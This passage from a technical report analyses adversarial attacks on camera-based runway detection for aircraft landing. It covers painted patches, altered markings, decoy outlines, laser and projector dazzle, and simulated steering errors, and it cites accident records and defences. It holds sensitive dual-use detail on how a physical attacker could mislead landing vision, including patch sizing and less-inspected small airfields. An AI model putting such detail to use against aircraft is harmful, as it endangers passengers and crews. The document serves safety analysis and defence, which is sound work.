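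The next table shows the 10 m square at successive points in the approach. The last column applies to a crop like Daedalean's, rescaled to 128 × 128 pixels.

| Distance | Size in the camera image (pixels) | Size in the crop (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 3.3 × 0.2 | 9.5 × 0.2 |
| 1,852 m | 11 × 0.6 | 9.5 × 0.4 |
| 556 m | 36 × 1.9 | 9.5 × 0.9 |
| 280 m | 71 × 3.6 | 9.5 × 1.6 |

The square's width in the crop stays constant, and its height stays below one pixel throughout the range in which Daedalean's prototype gives guidance. The first network, which searches the full image, receives more of the pattern unless the software shrinks the image first.

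Foreshortening matters less for large, plain shapes such as false runway outlines, which don't depend on fine detail. Adversarial patches like those researchers have tested on cars need detail in both directions, and when seen from a 3° approach path, they lose nearly all the detail along the line of sight.

Motion blur is a smaller problem for the attacker. The aircraft flies almost directly towards the pattern, so the pattern grows in the image but hardly moves. Rotation has more effect: if the nose pitches at 2° per second, the image moves 0.7 pixels during a 10-millisecond exposure, which is more than the square's height at 1 nautical mile. With the exposures of around a millisecond common in bright daylight, it moves about 0.07 pixels.

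### The last seconds

A pattern becomes clearest when the aircraft has the least room for error. At the Category I decision height of 60 m, the aircraft in this example is about 1,150 m away and the 10 m square is less than one pixel tall. The square reaches two pixels at about 510 m, when the aircraft is 27 m above the runway. At 70 m/s and without a flare, the aircraft would reach the ground in about 7 seconds. If the guidance went wrong at that moment and the warning took the full 6 seconds allowed in Category I, the crew would have little more than a second to react.

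The runway is also much clearer by then, with a near edge about 175 pixels wide at 510 m. The tracker and filter have followed it for most of the approach, so a sudden jump in position would stand out. Daedalean's prototype has already stopped giving guidance, so a late effect mainly concerns systems that continue to touchdown, which have the tightest limits.

A patch can be less effective at closer range. In oblique views, Yuan and Zhang's patches did far worse from under 1 m than from 1 to 3 m. Yuan and Zhang had computed each patch from a single view, and its effect weakened as the camera moved away from that view in distance or angle. Making a runway pattern work throughout the approach is harder than making it work only near the end, but no published experiment has tested either kind of pattern.

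### Painting at an airport

A pattern also has to stay in place unnoticed. Large airports fence their runways, control who enters and inspect the surfaces daily for debris and damage. Inspectors and pilots would probably notice a pattern tens of metres across. Small airfields often have fewer barriers and less frequent inspections, and landing guidance for general aviation would be most useful there.

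Tyre rubber, rain, sunlight and snow clearing gradually change the colours of a painted surface. None of the studies above tested a patch over weeks of traffic and weather, so it is unknown how quickly wear would weaken one. A worn patch could also be hard to investigate, because its effect might appear only in certain light or on certain approaches.

Hartnett and colleagues argue that a patch attack is a realistic threat only if no easier method would achieve the same result. A patch might hide a stop sign from a car's detector, for example, but a plastic sheet over the sign would too. The argument applies well to attacks that make a detector miss a runway, since anyone able to paint a large pattern there could disrupt landings more simply. It is less convincing for attacks that shift the runway's detected position, because a sheet over the runway would not make a landing system report a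 false position. No one tried to move a detection by a chosen distance in the printed-patch tests on cars or aircraft, so those tests provide no evidence that an attacker could do this with paint.

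## Altered markings, decoy outlines and surfaces mistaken for runways

A computed patch exploits the weaknesses of a particular network, whereas a line painted in the wrong place or a taxiway that resembles a runway can mislead any network or pilot that recognizes runways by shape and markings. Accident investigators have decades of records on how pilots respond to such scenes, but much less evidence exists on how networks respond.

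### What runway markings mean

The FAA's *Airport Marking Aids and Signs*, part of its manual for pilots, describes the US markings. Runway markings are white, and taxiway markings are yellow. The table's last column shows what would go wrong if landing software misread a marking or if the marking were in the wrong place.

| Marking | Meaning for a pilot | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stripes | The landing surface starts here; the number of stripes often indicates its width | Distance and touchdown point |
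| Designator (such as 28R) | The runway's compass direction, and left, centre or right if there are parallel runways | The whole position, because the software uses another runway's coordinates |
| Aiming point | Where to aim, about 311 m past the threshold | Distance |
| Side stripes | The runway's edges | Distance and height, or sideways position if only one edge is wrong |
| Displaced threshold (a white bar with arrows before it) | Land only beyond the bar | Distance, with a touchdown too early |
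| Yellow cross | The runway is closed | None in position, but the guidance leads to an unusable runway |

The FAA's *Standards for Airport Markings* (2020) specifies 12 threshold stripes for a runway 45 m wide, each 46 m long and 1.75 m wide, and designator digits about 18 m tall. From 1 nautical mile, a stripe is about two pixels wide in the earlier example camera's image, and the digits are about one pixel tall. At 556 m, where Daedalean's prototype stops giving guidance, the digits are only about three pixels tall. Software using this camera would therefore have to identify the runway another way, as Daedalean's does.

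Many runways lack some of these markings. The US scheme includes side stripes only on runways with precision approaches, and a small airfield's runway may have just a number and a centreline. Bougacha and colleagues included only runways with threshold stripes in LARD 2.0 and discarded images in which the markings were missing or badly degraded, so their results provide little evidence about small airfields or worn paint.

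### Taxiways that pilots took for runways

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 with 140 people on board approached San Francisco to land on runway 28R. The parallel runway to its left, 28L, had closed for construction about an hour earlier, and its lights were off. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018), the pilots had received notices of the closure but didn't have it in mind, and expected two open runways. They mistook 28R for 28L and lined up with taxiway C, to the right of 28R, where four airliners were waiting to take off.

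The waiting aircraft made the taxiway look more like a runway. Two of them had wingspans of about 61 m, the same as the runway's width, so their wingtip lights partly resembled runway edge lights. But the taxiway had green centreline lights and flashing yellow guard lights, which runways don't have. The captain noticed lights across the surface and asked the first officer to check with the tower that the runway was clear. The controller looked at runway 28R, which was empty, and confirmed the landing clearance.

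The pilots began a go-around at 27 m and sank to about 18 m over the second waiting aircraft before climbing. Neither pilot could identify what had alerted them. In the six seconds before the go-around, a pilot on the taxiway had asked over the radio, "where is that guy going?", and another crew had switched on their aircraft's lights. The Air Canada jet was also low enough for its landing lights to light up the surface. The controller told it to go around only after it had started climbing.

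A Delta crew had landed on 28R four minutes earlier despite similar confusion. They checked the lateral guidance from their navigation system, then saw the painted "28R" from about 90 m up. The Air Canada crew had forgotten to tune the ILS, so they had no lateral guidance to check. Neither crew saw the flashing white cross on 28L, which was 6 m across and faced aircraft approaching that runway.

An automatic warning could have alerted the crew to the mistake earlier. At the NTSB's request, Honeywell simulated the approach with an existing system that warns of taxiway landings. The system issued its warning at 72 m, which is 45 m above the point where the crew began their go-around.

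Pilots at Seattle-Tacoma repeatedly mistook Taxiway T for a runway in daylight. It became a full-length parallel taxiway in October 1999. By February 2004, crews had landed on it three times and nearly done so three more times, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004). An event in January 2005 was the eighth such event, according to an investigation summary on accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*.

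The taxiway looked much like runway 16R beside it. Both were concrete and similar in length, and their northern ends were aligned. The taxiway was 30 m wide, but with its shoulders the pavement was about 55 m wide, compared with 46 m for the runway. Low winter sun on the pavement could also hide the markings. The NTSB's findings on the February 2004 event included a visual illusion, a wet surface and sun glare.

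Sea-Tac put a cross beyond the taxiway's northern end in 2000, a larger one in 2003 and a lighted one in January 2004, but pilots kept mistaking the taxiway for a runway. The crew in the February 2004 event said they couldn't see the lighted cross until they were about half a mile from the taxiway. AviationPros' *Pilots Mistake Taxiway for Runway at Sea-Tac* (2005) reports that a captain landed on the taxiway in January 2004 despite knowing that other pilots had confused it with the runway and that the airport had put a cross there.

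In December 2015, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 landed on taxiway T in similar glare. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the first officer saw that the ILS showed the aircraft on the glide path but off to one side. He mentioned this but didn't pursue it, because the aircraft looked lined up with a runway. Nobody caught the error before touchdown. The Delta crew at San Francisco had resolved a similar doubt by checking their instruments.

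Markings on the taxiway surface seem to work better than crosses beyond its end. Palm Springs had almost 20 taxiway landings by 1995, when the airport painted "TAXI" in large letters and a winding centreline where aircraft had been touching down. The landings became rarer, and the airport reported none in the four years before the NTSB's 2004 letter. In Las Vegas, five aircraft landed on a taxiway within two weeks of a new runway opening in 1997, and the landings stopped after the airport painted similar markings. Tucson also reported success but partly credited its controllers. None of these was a controlled test, and the NTSB asked for research into why the markings appeared to work. The FAA's current standard includes a "TAXI" marking.

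Wrong-surface landings mostly involve small aircraft, the market for Daedalean's prototype. According to FAA figures cited by the NTSB, general aviation accounts for 85% of them, and 75% involve parallel runways. Airline crews have also landed at the wrong airport at night. In 2013, a Boeing 747 bound for an air base in Wichita landed at another airport, on a runway half as long as the intended one.

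During the Second World War, Britain built decoy airfields to draw German bombers away from real ones. Daytime decoys had dummy aircraft and imitation landing strips, while night decoys copied the lights of a working airfield and drew far more attacks. The bomber crews were looking for a target from high up, so their mistakes are weak evidence that a decoy would fool a pilot or camera on final approach.

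### What networks take for runways

Published tests of runway networks include false detections but rarely describe them in detail. In one of the clearest examples from a real flight, Daedalean's prototype briefly tracked a Florida river as a runway. *Methods and Results*, a Carnegie Mellon University student project, trained segmentation networks on two public runway datasets. Most of the false detections occurred when the runway was extremely far away or when the network picked out another runway at the same airport. The team's own version of VALNet, a published runway-segmentation design, sometimes labelled control towers as runway.

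A false region can also spoil a correct detection. The students fitted a centreline to each segmented runway. The median sideways error was only 2 pixels, but most of the large errors came from outlines with an IoU below 0.7. A decoy could therefore shift the centreline sideways if the network merged it with the real runway.

Parallel runways are a special case because a detector that reports the neighbouring runway has still correctly identified a runway. The LARD 2.0 test set contains 53,610 runways for which the aircraft is inside the approach cone, and 8,178 for which it is slightly outside. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways of the first kind, but it still found 4,632 of the second kind. Another detector, trained on both kinds, found 7,808. If the software that chooses between detected runways simply took the right-hand one of two, it could repeat the Air Canada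 crew's mistake.

The detector trained only on the first group returned 80,002 boxes. Since there are 61,788 labelled runways in total, at least 18,214 boxes must be duplicates, badly placed or around something else. Bougacha and colleagues don't break these down by type. The detector's high mAP@50 on the first group suggests that most of the surplus boxes had lower confidence than the correct ones. That would help a system that keeps just the most confident box, but only while the real runway is clearly visible.

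Some safety tests don't check for false detections. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) used a simulator to search for conditions in which a runway detector fails. It counted only missed runways as failures, so a detector that reported a taxiway as well as the runway would pass.

None of these studies measures the effect of adding a decoy outline or editing a marking. Researchers could do this in X-Plane, which allows changes to the runway surface, as the tyre-mark test on TaxiNet showed. Taxiway T would make a useful test case because cases of pilots mistaking it for a runway are well documented.

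### How a wrong width becomes a wrong position

PnP relies on the runway dimensions in the database, so an error in them becomes a position error. If the software calculates distance from the width of the runway's near edge, a wrong database width $W_{\text{db}}$ changes the true distance $Z$ to

$$Z' = Z\,\frac{W_{\text{db}}}{W_{\text{true}}}.$$

The calculated height changes by the same factor. Suppose an aircraft is 1,852 m from Seattle's taxiway T, and the software mistakes the taxiway for the 46 m-wide runway. If the network includes the shoulders in its outline, the calculated distance is about 1,540 m. If it leaves them out, the distance is about 2,780 m. GPS would reveal either error. But the ratio of height to distance remains correct, so a camera-only display would show the aircraft on a normal 3° path even though it was approaching the taxiway.

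A database and a network can also place a runway's corners at different points. To correct their database, Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector to find the threshold stripes and took the lower corners of the detector's bounding box as the runway's corners. Under the US standard, the stripes on a 46 m wide runway span 42 m, because they stop short of the edges. If a network found the corners of the stripes but the database listed the corners of the pavement, the measured width would be 9% too small. At 1 nautical mile, the estimated distance would be about 160 m too long and the estimated height 8 m too great.

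The effect on the landing would be much smaller, because the error shrinks in proportion to the distance. An aircraft that should cross the threshold at 15 m on a standard path would cross it at about 13.8 m.

### When the threshold moves

An airport may temporarily move a threshold during construction. In one FAA example, a notice closes 900 feet (274 m) at one end of a runway. Suppose this happens to the 3,000 m runway in the earlier example. The network correctly detects the new threshold, but the database still has the old one. The aircraft is 1,852 m from the new threshold, 1,578 m from the old one and 97 m above the runway.

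PnP matches the near corners in the image to the old threshold's coordinates. If it used only those corners, it would place the aircraft 1,852 m from the old threshold, which is 274 m too far back. But the far end hasn't moved, so the visible runway is shorter than the database runway, and no position fits all four corners exactly. With the camera's attitude fixed, the best fit is about 1,937 m from the old threshold and 102 m up, which is about 360 m too far back and 5 m too high. Each corner is within 1.4 pixels of its expected place for that position, so the mismatch would be hard to distinguish from the network's ordinary error.

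This large position error hardly affects the landing. A 3° path is 101.5 m high at 1,937 m from the threshold, so the system calculates that the aircraft is almost exactly on it. The aircraft is actually on the correct path to the new threshold.

The opposite mistake, detecting the old markings instead of the new ones, is more dangerous. The FAA notes that the old markings may remain visible in the closed section. If a network detected them, the camera guidance would lead the aircraft to the old threshold. A standard path meets the runway 286 m past its threshold, which here is only 12 m past the new one. The aircraft would cross the new threshold at a height of about 0.6 m instead of 15 m. Its wheels would probably touch down in the closed section, where there might be construction equipment. Even a touchdown at the 12 m point would be well short of the 60 m minimum in the automatic landing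 rules.

A comparison with GPS would catch this error only if the database contains the new threshold, because the camera and GPS positions would then differ by hundreds of metres. If the database still contains the old threshold, the two positions match and both lead to the closed section. The crew or the software would then need the closure notice to know that the guidance was wrong.

### Telling maintenance from tampering

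Ordinary airport work can produce the same image as a deliberate alteration. A temporarily closed runway may have no cross, depending on the reason for the closure and how long it lasts. Temporary crosses are often plywood or fabric, and a runway looks the same whether its cross blew away or someone removed it. When an airport closes a runway permanently, the FAA standard requires removing the threshold, designator and touchdown markings, but only recommends removing the centreline and edge markings. A network that relies mainly on the outline might still detect that runway.

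Even correct markings vary in position. Where two runways cross, the standard allows an airport to move the aiming point by up to 61 m. The Boeing prototype that Kouvaros and colleagues tested uses touchdown markings as keypoints, so a system like it would need each runway's actual measurements. If it relied on a standard layout, a 61 m shift in those markings could cause a distance error of about the same size. Other corners in their expected places would reduce the error.

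Repainting can also make a runway database out of date. The worldwide one that Bougacha and colleagues started from was usually a few metres off at the runway corners, and the errors could be larger after maintenance or repainting. A sideways error of a few metres is within the Category I limits but would use up part of the 16 m margin at touchdown.

An airport's records are the best way to tell maintenance from tampering, because a legitimate threshold change should come with a notice and a false marking would not. Inspectors could also compare the painted surface with the latest survey to find unauthorized paint and database errors. The FAA already encourages pilots to report confusing markings to the airport operator. Vision systems could help by recording every approach on which the camera and GPS positions disagree, since repeated disagreement at one runway would give inspectors a reason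 to check it.

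## Projected light and laser experiments on cameras

Light can change how a runway looks to a camera without anyone touching the surface, and it leaves no marks for inspectors to find once the source is off. Researchers have used projectors and lasers to mislead neural networks in laboratories and on roads. None of these experiments used runway images or an aircraft camera, so applying the results to a landing requires physical calculations.

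### How light gets into the picture

A projector can add a pattern of light to a surface, and a camera records it along with the ambient light the surface reflects. Projection only adds light, so it can't darken a white marking, and the pattern's contrast falls as ambient light increases. If a projector adds 500 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) to a wall in a room lit at 500 lux, the lit parts become twice as bright as the rest. In direct sunlight, about 100,000 lux, the same pattern would raise the brightness by only 0.5%.

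Light shining straight into the camera causes dazzle. Where the light exceeds the pixels' maximum reading, they saturate, so they all read the same and the detail is lost. Some of the light also scatters off the lens, dust and any protective window, and spreads a haze over the rest of the image. If a marking reads 200 and the pavement 100, a haze of 50 raises them to 250 and 150, so the marking is only about 1.7 times as bright as the pavement instead of twice. Automatic exposure may then darken the whole picture to compensate. People have similar trouble behind a windscreen. A helicopter pilot told the FAA that a laser beam was "bouncing and mirroring itself across all the glass".

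Flickering light can also interfere with the many cameras that have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image one row at a time. A rapidly flickering light is on for some rows and off for others, so it leaves a coloured stripe across the picture. The stripe's vertical position depends on when the light was on, so it can cross an object far from the light source. A global shutter exposes all rows at once and doesn't produce such stripes.

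### Projectors and infrared light

Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, shone a projector at objects in a laboratory and gave photographs of them to an image classifier, a network that labels a picture but doesn't locate anything in it. The light cut the network's confidence in the label "car" for a toy car from 89% to 43%. For a small printed picture, confidence fell from 98% to 22%. A score of 43% can still be the highest of all the labels, so the drop alone doesn't show that the network misidentified the car.

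*SLAP* (2020) projected light onto road signs and tested both object detectors and classifiers, indoors and outdoors. In favourable lighting, the detector missed the target object. Training the network on attacked images stopped most of the attacks.

*Invisible Reflections* (2024) used infrared laser light reflected off traffic signs, which is invisible to people but recorded by cameras without an infrared filter. The attack success rate was 100% indoors and at least 80.5% outdoors with a moving vehicle. A certified defence, which is supposed to prove that an attack can't change the network's output, was wrong in at least 33.5% of cases. A check based on the physical properties of infrared reflections detected 96% of the attacks.

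### A laser combined with a printed patch

In *L-HAWK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a printed patch that is harmless until a laser puts a coloured stripe across the camera's image. An attacker could leave the patch beside a road and activate it against one chosen vehicle. The team tried to use it to hide a real object, create a false one, or change an object's label and bounding box.

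In stationary tests, the laser was 30 m from the camera. The team scored the best 150 consecutive frames out of about 300. With the laser on, average success was 99.6% for hiding, 79.0% for creating and 84.4% for altering. The paper's own averages are higher because they include tests with the laser off, where success meant the patch had no effect. Results also varied between cameras. Against one detector, creating a false object succeeded in 97.3% of frames from a dashcam but 23.3% from a phone.

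The team then drove a car towards the patch at 5 km/h, starting 15 m from it, with the laser 50 m from the car. The light level was 511 lux, about that of a bright office. The first three columns of results below are averages over three detectors in this test. The last two come from tests at higher speeds, in which the team counted every usable frame.

| Goal | Known detector, best 50 frames | Known detector, best 150 frames | Other detectors, best 150 frames | All frames, 10 km/h | All frames, 50 km/h |
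|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100% | 98% | 80% | 100% | 84% |
| Create a false object | 83% | 44% | 17% | 85% | 52% |
| Change label and box | 69% | 34% | 15% | 69% | 32% |

The paper's headline success rate of 91.9% covers only hiding and creating in the best 50 frames, which is less than two seconds of video. Over 150 frames, or five seconds, creating and altering succeeded in fewer than half the frames, even against a known detector. The longer run is more relevant to a landing because its length is close to the 6 seconds that a Category I system may take to warn the crew.

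The 50 m attack distance in the headline is the distance from the laser to the car. The attack had almost no effect when Liu and colleagues moved the patch more than 12 m from the camera. At 13 m, the 60 cm patch was about 31 pixels wide in the image. A patch would have to be about 29 m across to look that wide to the earlier example camera from 1 nautical mile.

The attack worked in backlight (119 lux), at dusk (758 lux) and in daytime (2,237 lux). Its average success rate was 98.7% for hiding, 62.1% for creating and 50.4% for altering. Direct sunlight is about 45 times brighter than the daytime condition tested.

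### Fixed laser patterns

Earlier laser attacks that used no patch needed constant adjustment. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) instead tested bright streaks and green circles with fixed settings. According to a summary from Vanderbilt University, these patterns reduced object recognition accuracy and disrupted the combination of camera data with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The team also built a check that detected the attacks with over 90% accuracy on a compact computer.

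The summary does not report distances, light levels or how much accuracy fell. It also does not specify whether the team shone a laser at a camera or added the patterns to existing images. L-HAWK is therefore the better guide to what a real laser can do at a known distance.

Ordinary lights can also cause problems for cameras. *PaniCar* (2025) is about protecting driver-assistance cameras from the lights of emergency vehicles. Airports also have many flashing lights on vehicles and aircraft, so a landing system would need testing against these even if nobody attacked it.

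### Why dazzle hides a runway more easily than it moves one

Hiding an object was the most successful attack goal in every column of the L-HAWK table. The light only has to remove enough detail for the detector's confidence to fall below its cut-off, and saturation and haze both remove detail. Many different patterns of glare can do this, which may be why hiding also transferred best to other detectors.

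To shift a detected runway by a chosen amount, light would have to weaken the real edges and create false ones that stay convincing as the view changes. L-HAWK's altering attack came closest to this, but the published success rates don't measure how far the bounding boxes moved. The strongest evidence is therefore for lost detections, which are less dangerous than shifted ones.

Dazzle could still shift a box by accident. Suppose glare hides the left third of the runway and the detector draws a box around the rest. The box's centre moves right by a sixth of the runway's width, or 7.5 m for a 45 m runway. Its IoU with the true box is 0.67, so it still counts as correct under mAP@50. If the software calculated distance from the box's width, it would put the aircraft about 2,780 m from the runway when the true distance was 1,852 m. A second network that finds corners might do better, because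 it can learn to estimate the position of a hidden corner from the visible ones.

Saturation is easy to measure because software can count the pixels at their maximum value. If too many of them are near the runway, the software can stop the guidance and flag the loss, so the error doesn't go unnoticed. Faint haze and narrow stripes would be harder to detect this way.

### What changes on an approach

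Once a laser beam is much wider than it was at the source, its width grows in proportion to distance, so the light entering the lens falls with the square of distance. An aircraft 1 nautical mile away is 37 times farther than the car in the L-HAWK test, so the same beam would deliver roughly 1/1,400 as much light. Sunlight also makes the attack harder, because a camera uses shorter exposures in bright conditions and records less of the laser light.

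A controlled effect also needs the right brightness, whereas light meant only to dazzle the camera has no upper limit. Liu and colleagues compared three laser settings, and the middle one worked best, with 77.9% average success against 59.7% for the dimmest and 64.1% for the brightest. The light reaching an aircraft from a fixed source would become 11 times stronger as the aircraft approached from 1 nautical mile to 556 m, so a stripe that was too faint at the start could be too bright by the end.

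Movement makes it harder to keep the beam on the lens. An aiming error of 0.1° shifts the beam by 9 cm at 50 m but by 3.2 m at 1 nautical mile, although a beam that has spread out tolerates a larger error. Liu and colleagues attribute their lower success at higher speeds to the beam missing the camera more often. An airliner on approach flies about five times faster than their fastest car, but the direction from the laser to a distant aircraft can still change slowly, so speed alone doesn't rule out an attack.

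The runway also moves within the image. A pitch rate of 2° per second barely blurs a daylight image, but it shifts the runway by about 70 pixels a second in the example camera, which is more than the runway's height in the image at 1 nautical mile. Vibration would add smaller, faster movements. A stripe doesn't follow the runway, because the stripe's position depends on timing. In L-HAWK's digital tests, a stripe that covered only part of the patch succeeded 42% of the time on average against one detector.

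Filters can remove some of the attacker's light before it reaches the sensor. An infrared filter would block the light used in *Invisible Reflections*, and a narrow colour filter can block a laser of one known colour while leaving white markings visible. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) propose a polarizer in *Laser Shield*. A polarizer passes light waves that vibrate in one direction and blocks those at right angles to it. Laser light often vibrates mostly in one direction, so a correctly turned polarizer can block nearly all of it while passing about half of ordinary daylight. But the correct angle depends on the source and changes as the aircraft rolls.

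Software can also check the images for signs of an attack. *Laser Guard* filtered out about 70% to 75% of laser-altered street signs and 80% of other altered objects. It took about 24 milliseconds for laser spots and 57 for beams, which would be fast enough to finish between images on a camera that takes six a second. It missed at least a fifth of the attacks, too many for it to be the only safeguard. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, cut L-HAWK's success rate in digital tests from 94.4% to 41.6%, but it also lowered the detector's mAP from 45.4% to 34.5%.

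Comparing the camera with another sensor is a stronger check, provided the attacker can't mislead both. Khan and Hasan (2026) studied an attack in which an infrared projection and a second false signal make different sensors detect the same nonexistent object. They simulated the effect in the data rather than projecting any light. Against a landing system that checks its camera against GPS, an equivalent attack would have to produce a false runway position and a matching false GPS position, which is much harder than dazzling the camera.

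### How often people aim lasers at aircraft

Pilots reported 10,994 laser strikes in the United States in 2025, about 30 a day, according to the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). That was 14% fewer than in 2024. The decline continued in 2026, with 4,470 strikes from January to July, 24% fewer than a year earlier, according to AirPro News' *FAA Reports 24% Drop in Laser Strikes on Aircraft in 2026* (2026).

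Most laser strikes happen during landing, according to *North American Cockpit Laser Attacks* by ALPA, the airline pilots' union. KIRO 7's *FBI investigates laser attacks at Yakima airport* (2026) describes more than 19 reports in half a year at one Washington state airport, where pilots said a green beam followed them as they landed. Laser light can also reach much farther than an approach requires. Ryan's *Laser Targets 737 at 34,000 Feet Over Wisconsin* (2026) reports an apparent strike on an airliner more than 10 km up.

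The landing phase covers much more of the flight than a vision system does. NBAA, the US business aviation association, puts about 70% of laser strikes between 2,000 and 10,000 feet. On a 3° path to a runway at sea level, an aircraft at 2,000 feet is still more than 6 nautical miles out, while Daedalean's prototype starts giving guidance at 2 nautical miles, or about 640 feet. So at most about 30% of strikes would happen low enough to affect it. Most strikes also occur between 7 and 11 pm, when a system designed for daylight would often be out of use.

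The details behind these shares are limited. *Aviation Safety* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the FAA received completed questionnaires for only about 12% of 8,221 incidents over one year.

All these figures concern people. Pilots have reported 337 injuries since 2010, and the effects NBAA lists include startle, temporary blindness and afterimages. A camera has no afterimage and can recover in the next frame unless the light has damaged its sensor, but it could miss the runway in light that a pilot would barely notice. The strike reports therefore show that people often aim lasers at aircraft, but not how often a runway detector would fail as a result. On an aircraft with no pilot, a strike might go unreported unless the software recorded it.

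### False and missing runway lights

At night, a camera may capture little of the runway except its lights. NBAA warns that laser glare can hide these lights from pilots. AOPA's *Public safety spotlighted in effort to curb aircraft laser strikes* includes an FAA simulator image in which a beam hides the lights that show whether an aircraft is on the correct descent path. It also quotes a pilot who turned away from a laser and chose another runway. An automatic system would need to make a similar decision if glare hid the lights from its camera.

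A few missing lights should matter less than glare across the whole runway. Edge lights are typically about 60 m apart, so a 3,000 m runway has around 50 on each side, and a line fitted through them hardly changes if several are missing. The threshold lights matter more, because if the software doesn't detect them and takes the next pair of edge lights as the start of the runway, it moves the touchdown point about 60 m farther along. This can happen without an attack, since LED lamps emit much less infrared than the older lamps they replace and an infrared camera may not detect them.

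False lights could cause a larger shift, but only if they form a believable pattern. A complete false row could act like a painted edge in the wrong place, whereas one extra lamp would stand out from a regular row. The wingtip lights of the waiting airliners at San Francisco partly formed such a pattern by accident.

Genuine lights, like threshold stripes, can cause a width error. International standards allow edge lights up to 3 m outside the runway, so the two rows beside a 45 m runway may be 51 m apart. Software that mistook the rows for the runway's edges would underestimate the distance by 12%. At 1 nautical mile, the aircraft would seem about 220 m closer and 11 m lower than it is. The vertical error is just over the strict Category I limit, but it shrinks as the aircraft approaches.

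LARD and LARD 2.0 contain only clear daylight images, so neither can show how a detector would respond to false or missing lights. Researchers could first test this in a simulator by switching off individual lights or adding false ones, then measuring the position error in metres.

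## Closed-loop simulation of attacked and faulty approaches

Most of the attack studies above measure a network's response to a single image. During a landing, the network's output steers the aircraft, which changes the camera's next view of the runway. A closed-loop test includes this cycle and can show where the aircraft would end up. Researchers have run closed-loop tests of camera-guided landings with ordinary errors and difficult lighting, but there appears to be no published test that puts an adversarial patch or a computed perturbation into a simulated landing. The closest experiments involve taxiing aircraft.

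*PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that LARD and similar datasets contain individual images, without the continuous sequences needed to study navigation errors over an approach. Its simulator produces such sequences, along with inertial measurements and the aircraft's true position. But the simulator replays a fixed flight path, so a wrong position estimate doesn't change the next image. It could show how long the error caused by an attack lasts, but not where the aircraft would land.

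### One bad image and a constant error

A simple model shows why the duration of an error matters so much. An aircraft flies along the centreline at 70 m/s, 1 nautical mile from the threshold, and its camera takes six images a second. A filter follows the aircraft's movement correctly and shifts its position estimate a tenth of the way towards each new measurement. For every 10 m of estimated offset from the centreline, the autopilot moves the aircraft back at 1 m/s. If $m_k$ is the sideways error in image $k$, $e_k$ the error that remains after filtering and $y$ the aircraft's true offset, then

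$$e_k = 0.9\,e_{k-1} + 0.1\,m_k, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\frac{y + e}{10\ \text{s}}.$$

If one image places the aircraft 15 m too far right, the filtered position moves by 1.5 m, and the error then shrinks by a tenth with each correct image. The autopilot steers slightly left, but the aircraft stays within about 18 cm of the centreline.

If every image has the same 15 m error, nearly all of it enters the filter's estimate within a few seconds. The autopilot keeps steering left until the estimated offset is close to zero. The next table shows the aircraft's true offset in each case and for a constant shift of 16 pixels, which equals 15 m at the start but less as the aircraft gets closer.

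| Time after the error begins | One bad image | Constant 15 m error | Constant 16-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 0.16 m | 5.4 m | 4.8 m |
| 10 s | 0.11 m | 8.5 m | 6.9 m |
| 26 s (at the threshold) | 0.02 m | 13.7 m | 4.8 m |

With the constant error, the aircraft crosses the threshold almost 14 m left of the centreline while the system calculates an offset of 1.3 m. The aircraft settles near a false centreline 15 m to the left, so the true offset stays bounded. Many autopilots also respond to the sum of past errors, which would move the aircraft the last 1.3 m onto the false line.

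A real aircraft has to bank and turn before it moves sideways, so these figures only illustrate the pattern. The model also assumes the attack has the same effect from every position. In practice, the view changes as the aircraft steers and drifts, which could make a painted pattern more or less effective.

### Simulated landings with a camera

Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, simulated a Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engine aircraft, landing at Ann Arbor in X-Plane. The landing system's neural network first draws a box around the runway. Conventional software then matches that part of the image to stored pictures of the approach, locates the runway's corners and calculates the aircraft's pose with PnP. A Kalman filter tracks the corners and uses its own prediction if a detected corner jumps too far from its last position.

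The PID controller adjusts the rudder, ailerons, elevator and throttle to keep the aircraft on a 3° path. It responds mainly to the current error and the error's sum over time, and less to its rate of change. Vision supplies the aircraft's position only for the last 800 m before the threshold.

The team wrote five requirements for a safe final approach, covering forward, sideways and vertical speed, as well as sideways position and height. They then used a search tool called Breach for falsification, which means varying the disturbances in a simulation to find a flight that breaks a requirement. First they gave the controller the true position and added noise to one quantity at a time.

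| Quantity | Average error of the vision system | Largest noise with no violation found | Requirement at risk from larger noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to threshold | 4.4 m | 15% of the distance | Vertical speed |
| Sideways position | 0.28 m | 6.5 m | Sideways speed |
| Height | 0.69 m | 16% of the height | Vertical speed |
| Pitch | 0.06° | 6° | Vertical speed |
| Roll | 0.07° | 2° | Sideways speed |
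| Heading | 0.04° | 2.5° | Sideways speed |

The vision system's errors were well within these limits, and flights that began on the correct path met every requirement. But Breach tried only five samples at each noise level, so a longer search might find violations at lower levels.

Failures appeared when the aircraft started off the path. When it used its true position, the aircraft could start up to 6 m to one side or 7 m to the other and still meet the requirements. When it used vision, those distances fell to 4 m and 6 m. In some flights the vision system stopped giving usable positions, usually because the aircraft was swinging so severely that the runway left the picture. This failure is specific to closed-loop operation, where poor steering causes a lost detection, which makes the steering worse. A test on separate images from a well-flown approach would miss it.

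Shoouri and colleagues used no adversarial images, and their requirements would miss some dangerous shifted detections. The sideways position limit is an angle of 2° measured from a point 3,048 m beyond the threshold, so it allows an offset of 106 m at the threshold. The aircraft in the 15 m example would meet both this limit and the sideways speed limit of about 1.5 m/s, because it never moves sideways faster than about 1.1 m/s. The simulations had no wind and covered only the approach, not the flare or touchdown. An attack test using this set-up would need to add a limit on where the wheels touch down.

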